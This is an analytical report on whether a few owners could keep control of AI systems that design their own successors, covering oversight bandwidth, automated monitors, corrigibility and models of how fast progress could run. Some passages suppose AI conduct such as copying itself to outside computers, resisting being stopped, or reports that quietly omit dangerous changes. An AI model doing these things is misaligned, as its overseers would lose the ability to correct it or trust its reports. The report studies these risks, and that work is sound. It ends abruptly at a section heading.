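# Whether a few powerful people could keep control of AI systems that improve themselves

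## The question and its terms

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. The idea was theoretical for decades, but in 2026 leading AI companies describe it as close. At each of these companies, a small number of people make the final decisions about what to build, run and switch off. Experts disagree about whether such a group could keep checking, correcting and stopping AI systems that outgrow human understanding.

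Suppose that ten people hold final authority over AI systems that design their own successors, and that each system takes about a month to design the next. A successor is the next system in the chain, designed wholly or partly by the one before it. After a year, the ten people are responsible for a system twelve designs away from the last one that human engineers built. They still own the data centres, approve the budgets and have the legal power to order a shutdown. Whether they are still in charge depends on what they can find out about the twelfth system, whether it would change what it was doing if they told it to, and what would happen if they tried to turn it off.

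In this report, "oligarchs" means the few people with final authority over the most capable AI systems, such as company heads, controlling owners, heads of state and senior officials. The word implies nothing about their character. Today most of them would come from a few companies. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft all had plans for increasingly automated AI development under some form of human supervision. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, adds start-ups such as Recursive, whose whole business depends on the idea.

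Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, who have formal authority over the chief executive, but these arrangements differ between firms and can change quickly. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) says that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A listing brings in outside owners, but whether they gain any say depends on the votes attached to their shares.

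Two examples from the same weeks show some of what a company can decide for itself. Anthropic commissioned METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic then redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The November 2026 post *Iron Makes Iron* notes that when Anthropic told prospective investors it might "imminently" reach "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", it was applying a definition from its own safety policy. A government could also be among the few in control if it directed such a company or took it over, and officials would then have final authority.

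### The public's hold and the owners' hold

The public may have some control over the oligarchs through elections, courts, markets and regulators, but the question of the ten people is whether those oligarchs can control the AI.

In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a 2025 post on his blog dw2, David Wood compares two problems. The familiar AI control problem is that humans may be unable to control a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans, and large human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. Wood's "oligarch control problem" is that most of humanity may be unable to control the owners of somewhat less advanced systems, once those systems can do almost every job better than people. He doubts that rival AIs or rival oligarchs would keep one another in check, as some people hope, because he expects each to fear an attack from the others, especially when one more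 advance would give one of them a brief lead. He also doubts that we can rely on AIs lacking a survival instinct or on oligarchs having good morals, because he thinks the incentive to secure their own position would override either.

The owners are the danger in the oligarch problem, but in the AI control problem they are potential victims along with everyone else, since Wood's superintelligence leaves no human with a real say. An owner could therefore be beyond the control of courts and voters and still be unable to control the AI, or could be tightly bound by law and control it firmly. The public's control over the ten people matters here only where it changes their control over the AI. For instance, an outside inspector might find a fault that their staff had missed, or fear of losing office might push them to give the AI more freedom than they thought wise.

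### Degrees of recursive self-improvement

The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good in 1965. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Recent accounts, including Conitzer's, tend to quote the explosion and leave out this condition. It matters a good deal for the ten people, because they would be relying on the machine's own advice to control it.

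The term "recursive self-improvement" came later; Salvaggio credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. People now use it for anything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself with no help at all, as the technology writer Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, observes. It is easier to think of a scale:

- **AI speeds up human researchers.** People direct the work and use existing models to write code for the next ones. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that this has gone on for years.
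- **AI carries out whole pieces of research under supervision.** Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development in this sense.
- **AI does all the work, and people supply hardware or approve proposed steps.** Conitzer raises this case and doubts that the people approving would go on understanding what they approve.
- **A closed loop.** No step needs human work or human approval.

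The oligarchs' position changes as AI systems do more of the work of improving themselves. While human researchers still do much of it, the oligarchs can stop the process by sending them home. Once people only approve changes, the oligarchs have a veto, and how useful it is depends on how well they can judge the proposed changes. In a closed loop, the process continues unless someone interrupts it from outside.

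Another test of recursive self-improvement, besides how much human labour remains, is whether a gain in the system also makes it better at producing further gains. Wen (2026) uses this test in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature. A program that tunes itself a hundred times by the same fixed method would fail it, however little human help it needed, because "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement." Wen finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones, but the studies do not yet establish self-improvement that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates.

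Specialists also run into this ambiguity. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to name the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including fixing weaknesses in computer security, deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI, and making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. The group soon realised that it had to be clearer about whether a process counted as recursive self-improvement if humans still had to do some of the steps, or if they only had to approve them.

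Conitzer came to think that people disagreed more deeply about what would happen. He sets aside the possibility that self-improvement fizzles out and describes three other outcomes. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, confined mostly to the digital world. It might act in the physical world on its own, running factories and robots, while still reasoning in terms that people can follow. Or it might conceive of the world so differently that people could not give it useful feedback even if it asked, much as a dog cannot advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Ten people with the same legal powers would be in a quite different situation in each case.

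### Control, alignment and obedience

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, offers a definition of control that one can check item by item. It comes from his paper "Control Inversion", which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, reviewed when it appeared. For Aguirre, meaningful human control over an AI system requires five properties:

1. Comprehensibility: people can understand the system.
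2. Goal modification: they can change what it aims at.
3. Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits to what it does.
4. Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision.
5. Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

A group can have some of these properties without having all of them. For example, the ten might be able to cut the power to a system whose designs none of them understood. They would then have the fifth property without the first, and would have to guess when to cut the power.

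Alignment, unlike control, is how closely a system's aims match what some person or group wants them to be. A system could share its owners' aims exactly and still be beyond their power to stop. For a while at least, firm limits could also hold a system whose aims conflict with theirs. Obedience is one kind of alignment, to the instructions or intentions of particular people, whatever those are. An obedient AI might serve its ten owners faithfully and harm everyone else, so the public has reason to fear obedience that the owners would welcome.

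The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, and instruction is the ability to convey what it should do. Control, in a narrower sense than Aguirre's, is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. Shutting the system down is the plainest example, since it overrides every other instruction. An owner whose AI has always followed orders has seen that instruction works, but may know very little about whether they could keep control if it failed.

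Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls it the most important requirement and also the most paradoxical, because a corrigible superintelligence "accepts constraints it could overcome". If it accepts them because it values doing so, someone must first have given it that value, which requires solving the alignment problem. The paper allows that a capable system might instead conclude that it should be corrigible, because human trust helps it work well among other agents. In either case, the owners' control would depend on the system's continued willingness to accept it.

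Control is nominal when the people in charge keep formal authority over a system but can no longer assess its choices. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI tool has labelled the defendant "high-risk". The judge has full power to disagree, but Conitzer asks whether any judge ever will, and he thinks it would be harder still to push back against a superhuman AI arguing about an even more capable one. The authority to shut a system down can also become nominal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the right to switch a system off but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

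In economists' terms, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about it than the principal does. Here the ten are the principals and the AI is their agent. An overseer is a person or another AI system that judges whether the agent's work is acceptable. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more widely. They complain that writers on "loss of control" seldom say what there is to lose, and they propose that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so long as the result was not bound to happen anyway. This takes four things: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets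 in the way ("requisite variety"); and enough agreement among the goals of the system's parts. Their definition does not mention power over an AI, so people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the machines, and they could also lose it to disruption by an AI that had gained control of nothing.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same ten people. Suppose they ask the twelfth system for a cheaper battery and get one, and get everything else they ask for, but none of them can tell any longer how the system works or what else it is doing. They fail Aguirre's first test. By the definition of Chin and colleagues, they are in control at the level of batteries but perhaps not at the level of deciding what their company will become. Chin and colleagues therefore insist that any claim about control should state who has it and at what level.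 Aguirre's list is still the better fit for a question about control of the AI itself, because owners who get everything they ask for may not yet have asked for anything the system would refuse.

### Three positions

Aguirre believes that the first party to build a superintelligence would soon lose control of it, because it would think too fast and too deeply for people to direct, and that being first would only decide who released it. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, a digest of an earlier essay of his, says that such an AI would absorb power rather than grant it to its owners. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which sorts experts' public statements by what they predict,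 calls this family of views the extinction doctrine because it predicts human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Aguirre thinks that systems with mathematically verified properties, extended slowly and with extreme care, might in theory stay under control, but that this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

Other writers expect the owners to keep control and to gain unmatched power through it. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. On this view, whoever first has AI that can do most or all of AI research, even by a small margin, pulls further ahead, turns the lead into new weapons and means of cyberattack, and can then disarm every rival with little loss to itself. Their sources include *Situational Awareness*, an essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that whoever controls superintelligence could quite possibly seize power from everyone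 without it, and a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks and others. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, though they add that many experts hedge between doctrines. The dominance doctrine differs from the extinction doctrine in its central belief that a superintelligence's operators will have the technical means to control it. Hadshar (2025), in *AI might let a few people control everything*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the prospect of owners gaining such power as a danger to everyone else.

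Other writers think the answer depends on speed, institutions and the limits on what the systems may do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says the people responsible would need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. They need not approve every action by hand, because narrow permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures can handle part of the task. Control is therefore a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, and putting a human in the chain of decisions does not establish it. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, which people can strengthen or allow to weaken well before any superintelligence exists. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, defends the use of AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice but calls for laws and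 norms worldwide to keep humans in control of it "not just in name but in actual fact".

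## How much a few people could follow and decide

Ten people can judge only as much of an AI system's work as they can take in. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how fast people read, remember and act, and we can use these measurements to work out how much the owners could examine themselves. They would have to learn about the rest from someone or something else.

### What people can take in

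Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits of information a second in almost anything they do. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can single out one thing among about a million, which is why the game Twenty Questions works. The player who chooses the thing takes a few seconds to think of it, so those 20 bits come at a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

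The two neuroscientists count only the differences that change the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist, for whom pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. An advanced typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one arrangement out of 43 billion billion, which is roughly 12 bits a second. The champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards reached 18 bits a second.

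The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table lists 5 bits a second for memorising strings of ones and zeros, and 28 to 45 for reading English. All of these tasks have a correct answer, so we can infer little from the estimate about how long someone needs to decide whether a research programme is wise. Their observation that people think about one thing at a time may matter more for the ten owners. At a party we follow one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Ten owners can therefore follow about ten lines of work at once.

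Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has proposed a way round this. Zheng and Meister quote him saying in 2018 that his company Neuralink existed to build a fast link between brain and computer, because "we have a bandwidth problem." They predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well. The implants they review were slower than a keyboard. One decoded imagined handwriting at 1.5 bits a second, and another decoded attempted speech at half a typist's speed.

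Overseers mostly read, and the evidence on reading speed is better. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most fall between 175 and 300. Careful reading is probably slower. In an older theory that Brysbaert describes, Carver put reading to pass a test at 200 words a minute and reading to memorise at 138. Carver also put ordinary reading at 300, well above Brysbaert's average, so his slower rates may be too high as well. Education Progress cites a 2018 study by He and colleagues for a maximum reading speed of about 800 words a minute.

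### Ten readers and 30,000 agents

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Each agent is a copy of an AI model that works on a task by itself, writing its reasoning, code and messages as it goes.

Ten people reading for eight hours a day at 238 words a minute would cover about 1.1 million words a day. Anthropic has not said how much its agents write, so this estimate assumes that each produces 50 tokens a second around the clock and that a token averages 0.75 words. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model writes one at a time. Under these assumptions, the agents write about 97 billion words a day, about 85,000 times as much as the ten people can read.

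These assumptions are rough, and some probably exaggerate the gap. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, and much of what they write is of no interest to anyone. The table shows how much the result changes under different assumptions.

| What changes | Words written for each word the ten can read |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85,000 |
| Everyone reads 800 words a minute | 25,000 |
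| The agents write only a tenth of the time | 8,500 |
| Both of these | 2,500 |
| Both, and only 1% of the text needs reading | 25 |
| Ten times as many agents, otherwise as at first | 850,000 |

In the most favourable case, 250 very fast readers could read the 1% of the material that needs reading. A large company could hire that many people, but it would first have to identify that 1%.

The original factor of 85,000 multiplies three numbers. Each agent writes about nine times as fast as an average person reads, it works three times as many hours, and there are 3,000 agents for each owner. Most of the gap comes from the number of agents, and companies have long managed more workers than their directors can watch. An owner who divided an eight-hour day equally among 3,000 agents would have just under ten seconds for each.

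They could appoint supervisors instead. Suppose one person can supervise ten agents, which may be too many when the agents work this fast. The company would then need three layers of staff between the owners and the agents, with 3,000 supervisors on each shift, 300 managers above them and 30 more above those. Each owner would deal with three people. This is possible, but it would give up much of the saving that made the agents attractive.

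Companies already feel some of this strain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If judging results is one of those tasks, human checking will account for a larger share of the delay each time the agents improve.

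### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's "Control Inversion" describes a hypothetical chief executive who experiences time fifty times more slowly than the rest of her fast-growing company. During her forty-hour week, each employee works 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. If she takes ten minutes to answer a question, the employee who asked it waits more than eight hours. Her staff can either wait for her constantly or stop asking her about most things.

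In the story, the chief executive can lose control even if all her staff are loyal. Aguirre thinks that the goals of a superintelligence and its owners would diverge, and that people would lose the contest to control it. But he also argues that even with perfect alignment, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control "either impossible or meaningless". Control is impossible if the chief executive insists on deciding everything herself, because she cannot keep up, and meaningless if she signs whatever her staff put before her, because she is then no longer deciding anything.

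The factor of fifty is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Aguirre (2025) suggests in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, while the agents in the reading example write less than twenty times as fast as an advanced typist. The exact factor matters less than whether the company can tolerate delay. The chief executive could order that nobody change the company's direction without her approval and then take as long as she liked. Her employees would lose months of their time, but she would keep control. Speed alone makes oversight delay the company's work, and how much that delay harms the company depends partly on what its rivals are doing.

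Waiting doesn't help if she could never understand the proposal. Complexity and depth of thought are therefore the stronger part of Aguirre's case, though fewer measurements support that part. Reading rates show how long people take to read a document, but no experiment has shown that there is a subject no human could understand, however long they studied it.

Chin and colleagues' definition of control included "requisite variety", the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to handle what can go wrong. Suppose that 1,000 different things can go wrong, that the owners have ten possible responses, and that no single response turns two different problems into the same outcome. Even if the owners always choose the best response, at least 100 different outcomes (1,000 divided by ten) remain possible. If only one outcome is acceptable, the owners would need 1,000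 responses, one for each problem, to always get it.

Under Ashby's law, a simple controller can sometimes control something complicated, because the law applies only when each response leaves different troubles with different outcomes. A working power switch does not meet that condition. It has only two settings, but turning it off stops every activity in the building. The owners can therefore have a reliable way to stop a system they could never steer in detail. They can also add to their possible responses by employing staff and machines, provided they can control those.

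### Sampling, rules and delegation

Rulers don't read everything that officials write in their name. They inspect a few cases, make rules that cover many others and appoint people to deal with the rest. The owners of an AI may not need to do more than this to control it.

Sampling works better than one might expect from the 85,000 figure, because the number of records the owners need to check hardly depends on how many there are. If one record in a hundred has a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record, whether the agents produced a million records or a billion. If only one record in a million has the fault, the owners would need to check about three million for the same chance of finding one. At 1,000 words per record, that would take the ten readers seven years. Random checks can show that an AI is often careless, but they are a poor way to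 find a single occasion when it copies itself to an outside computer.

Anthropic uses machines to find rare events. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action of the company's agents before it took effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system searched the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. It passed about 50 of the most urgent to people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the flagged transcripts were one or two in every thousand. The agents must therefore have produced between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and only one in a million or two reached a person by this route. Ten people could easily read fifty transcripts a week, but they would be relying on machines to select the right ones.

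Setting rules takes less of the owners' attention than deciding case by case. At 10 bits a second, one owner could in principle specify 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day, or nearly 58,000 words at Zheng and Meister's rate for typing. That is ample for a list of things the AI must never do. The owners would still have to find out whether the AI was following the list, and someone would have to interpret the rules in situations nobody had foreseen. For instance, a rule against "unapproved changes to the successor's goals" is of little use unless somebody can tell which changes affect those goals.

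Delegation to machines might even give the owners more control. Sloan (2025), in *The cybernetic CEO*, quotes an argument that AI agents will give the people who run companies "far greater cybernetic control" over their teams, because today their orders have to pass down long chains of command. Managers can misunderstand an order or quietly ignore it, and agents that answered directly to the top could prevent this. Aguirre's chief executive would then be much better informed than any real one. The argument is persuasive about human employees, but it assumes that the AI agents carry out orders and report back faithfully, which the owners still need to establish.

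### Who chooses what the owners read

Suppose an AI assistant reads everything and writes a daily report that the ten owners can finish by evening. At the ratio in the reading example, the report can include one word for every 85,000 the assistant reads, or about one word per novel. The owners could miss something they needed to know even if every sentence in the report were true.

Suppose the twelfth system has made 400 changes in designing the thirteenth, and an assistant's report to the owners has room for five. Most of the changes save electricity or memory, but one makes the new system slightly less willing to stop halfway through a task. If the assistant lists the five largest savings, its report is accurate but omits that change. To include it, the assistant must identify its effect and rank it above savings worth a great deal of money, as the owners would. The assistant therefore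 has to be aligned with the owners as well as truthful, so they would be relying on its alignment to find out whether the new system is aligned.

They could ask several assistants to check for dangerous changes and compare the answers. If each assistant misses a dangerous change one time in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, two of them will both miss it only one time in a hundred. But two copies of the same model may well miss the same changes, and then the second copy adds almost nothing. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

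The owners may not be able to bypass the reports by looking inside the system. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that today's neural networks are incomprehensible from within because they consist of enormous numbers of connected units with almost no internal structure that an engineer could take apart and examine. Researchers mostly study how a finished network responds and look for patterns in its numbers. This objection would weaken if a successor were built from parts that people could inspect, but the owners would have to insist on such a design while they could still check that they had got it. They would also have more parts to inspect than they could read about.

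Many people who work on safety in and around the leading companies hope to automate alignment research by having AI systems work on keeping later systems aligned. Conitzer thinks some help from AI is sensible, but full automation seems to him a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people did. If they got it wrong, no human would be there to correct it later. He adds that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in just the last two years. He is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated these failures, which people noticed because they were still involved.

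### When an obedient AI has nothing useful to ask

How much these difficulties matter depends on which of Conitzer's three outcomes occurs. If the AI stays mostly confined to computers, the owners can still judge many results without following the work, such as whether a program runs or a system keeps intruders out. They may overlook harmful side effects, but they know what they asked for.

An AI that runs factories and robots while still reasoning in human terms would be harder to oversee. An owner with enough time could understand any one of its decisions, but there would be far too many to study them all. The owners would depend on samples and summaries. An honest AI could help them a great deal by pausing before important steps to explain its choices.

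In the remaining case, people understand the AI's choices no better than Conitzer's dog understands a move to Japan or Turkey, and even an honest AI can do little to help them. Suppose the dog has two buttons, one for each country, and its owner has promised to move to whichever one it picks. The dog presses a button and the family moves. The owner has kept the promise, but the dog's wishes did not influence the decision, because the dog could not connect either button with anything it wanted.

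The ten owners would be in the same position if their AI asked them to choose between two designs whose consequences they could not understand. The AI could explain the choice in simpler terms, but it would have to decide what to leave out, and the owners would probably choose whichever design the explanation favoured. Even if the AI waited a year for their answer and followed it exactly, they would have only nominal control, because the answer would reflect almost none of their own judgement.

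Conitzer reports that some people do not believe such a case is possible. They think human intelligence is universal, so that we can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. Conitzer doubts this. Physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments, but he suspects that quantum theory is already at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively, and that seeing what a theory makes possible may take more than predicting correctly. For example, an alien with no intuition for ordinary mechanics might predict the result of every experiment with moving bodies and still never think of the wheel.

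Neither side can prove its case, but even if people can eventually understand anything, the owners need time to do so. Suppose they need three months of study to fully understand each new system, while the AI designs a successor every month. After a year they would have understood four systems out of twelve. They could keep up only by making the AI wait, and the wait would grow if each design were harder to understand than the one before. The belief that people can eventually understand anything therefore supports slowing self-improvement down, and gives little reassurance to owners who do not plan to slow it.

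Conitzer does not claim to know which outcome is likely. He points out that Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself seems to predict a much milder outcome, in which drug trials and elections take as long as they do now. He cannot see how anyone would show that the AI will keep reasoning in human terms, and he is not sure anyone has thought much about the question.

Even in the hardest case, the owners would keep some influence. Just as Conitzer's dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, the ten could still tell the AI that they want to stay alive, stay healthy and avoid a war. Those wishes might rule out many terrible plans. The AI would have to work out everything else, including which plans would actually keep the owners safe.

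An owner who wanted authority over the AI only for the wealth or security it brings might be content with that, since he loses nothing as long as the AI provides them. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a quickly written forum post, instead treats the loss of human autonomy as a catastrophe even if the agents are aligned. This disagreement is about what is worth having, so no measurement can resolve it. But the contented owner also runs a practical risk. If one successor in the chain were slightly less loyal than the last, he would have to notice the difference from the results alone, and the results might look the same for a while.

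## How fast self-improvement could run

The faster an AI improves itself, the more it changes between its owners' decisions. Suppose the ten owners meet every month. If the AI's capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.19 between meetings. At ten times that pace, it grows by a factor of about 5.7, so what the owners learned at one meeting is a poor guide to the system they discuss at the next.

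Capability has no natural unit, so a doubling needs a definition. Economists who study the question often use software efficiency. Software is twice as capable by this measure if it does the same work with half the computing power, so its owners could run twice as many AI workers on the chips they already have. Twice as many workers of a familiar kind are easier to oversee than one worker that thinks in a new way, so doublings measure the pace of change better than they measure how hard the system is to understand.

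AI can grow quickly without improving itself. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on chips, and algorithms need a third of the computing for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to growth of ten times a year, or about 1.2 times a month.

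Self-improvement could also raise the growth rate. Exponential growth has a fixed rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the quantity that is growing, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity does this, and Genewein and colleagues note that friction usually bends such curves into an S-shape long before that date. Nobody knows at what point the curve would bend for AI research.

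### When each doubling comes sooner

The standard growth model depends mainly on r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far. Further progress takes more research because researchers use up the easy ideas. For example, they can remove the duplicated text from a model's training data only once, and then have to look for something harder.

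If AI does all the research, each doubling of capability also doubles the research workforce. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many workers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes four.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
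|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Third | 7.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 9.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 13.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| All five | about 40 | 20 | about 13 |

At r = 1.5, the seventh doubling takes one month. By the time it starts, fourteen and a half months have passed and the software is 64 times as capable as at the beginning. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would follow in the next five months. Physical limits would prevent that, but owners who met monthly would have had fourteen meetings to deal with the first six doublings and would have about five for all the rest.

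### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and research staff by about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives r = 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to sustain the next doubling.

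Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Two papers published by Forethought, a research organisation, are among the best-known arguments that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's comparison, the first, by Eth and Davidson, has a range of 1 to 4. The second, by Davidson and Houlden, has a central estimate of 1.2, based on the history of computer vision, and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill obtained 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, but Erdil and colleagues obtained 0.83 for computer chess. At 0.83, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and at 1.89 it takes about 28% less time.

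In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill's work. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary, and all of it comes from periods when people did most of the research.

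A single r also treats research as a quantity, as if enough weak researchers could replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli thinks this implausible, and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The usual model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress:

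- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much work AI gets from each unit of computing on the tasks it can already do.

An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks and does less work on each. Tadepalli's central estimate for the return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of one, but the estimate for efficiency is only just above it at 1.07. Both ranges extend below one. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli points out that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect only the spread of the published evidence. Knowing how fast efficiency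 is improving would resolve more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs combined.

In this model AI never takes over every task, yet progress can still accelerate without limit. Keeping some people at work on research is therefore not enough to keep progress slow. The effect depends on how much of the work they keep. By Tadepalli's formula, if people kept half of it, measured in hours of human labour, research capacity could never exceed about six times what the same staff could do alone, however many AI workers joined them. If people kept one hour in a hundred, the limit would be more than 100,000 times. A brief human sign-off takes very little of the labour, so it would hardly limit speed in this way.

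The limit of six is uncertain because it depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Across the range Tadepalli considers, reserving half the work for people gives a limit anywhere from two to almost 60. Owners who used this rule to slow their AI would not know beforehand how much the rule would slow it.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

Adding researchers helps little if they are all waiting for the same computers. Testing whether an idea improves an AI model usually requires training a model with it, which takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

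*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. It reaches opposite answers under two assumptions. In the basic model, thinking and chips are good substitutes, so a large AI workforce could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. The other model allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI models. In that model, thinking and chips are needed together, so a larger AI workforce would not speed up research without more chips.

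The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a very large one, but researchers already predict some large-scale results from tiny models, and AI researchers might get better at this. The wage and computing data behind the estimates are also poor.

Some algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals the computing power used in training multiplied by whichever is smaller, that power or the quality of the algorithms. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Past algorithmic progress has favoured large models in roughly this way, though much less sharply. But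 researchers may have looked for algorithms suited to large models because their companies kept buying chips. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for and found algorithms that didn't need more.

Progress could also come in spurts. An AI might be very good at improving one part of the training process but little help with the rest. For example, if a program already runs its chips at half their possible efficiency, even a perfect engineer can only double its speed. Once AI has made such gains, the parts it cannot improve limit the pace again. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work with quick, clear tests, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier areas. The owners might then have a system that writes code far better than they can but is still ordinary at much else.

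Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues note that the longest runs can last three months or more. If every successor needed a run of that length, the ten owners would face about four new systems a year, however clever the AI became. Each system could be a larger step than the last, so the owners would have more to understand at each decision, but they would also have longer to prepare. Companies may avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training or by finding ways to train faster, though nobody knows how much either approach can achieve.

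A chip bottleneck would be useful to the owners because chips are physical things that they buy and assign. They could slow research by assigning it fewer chips. If AI researchers learned to do without large experiments, limiting chips would be less effective, and the owners would need other ways to slow the AI down.

### What mandatory approvals do to a fast agent

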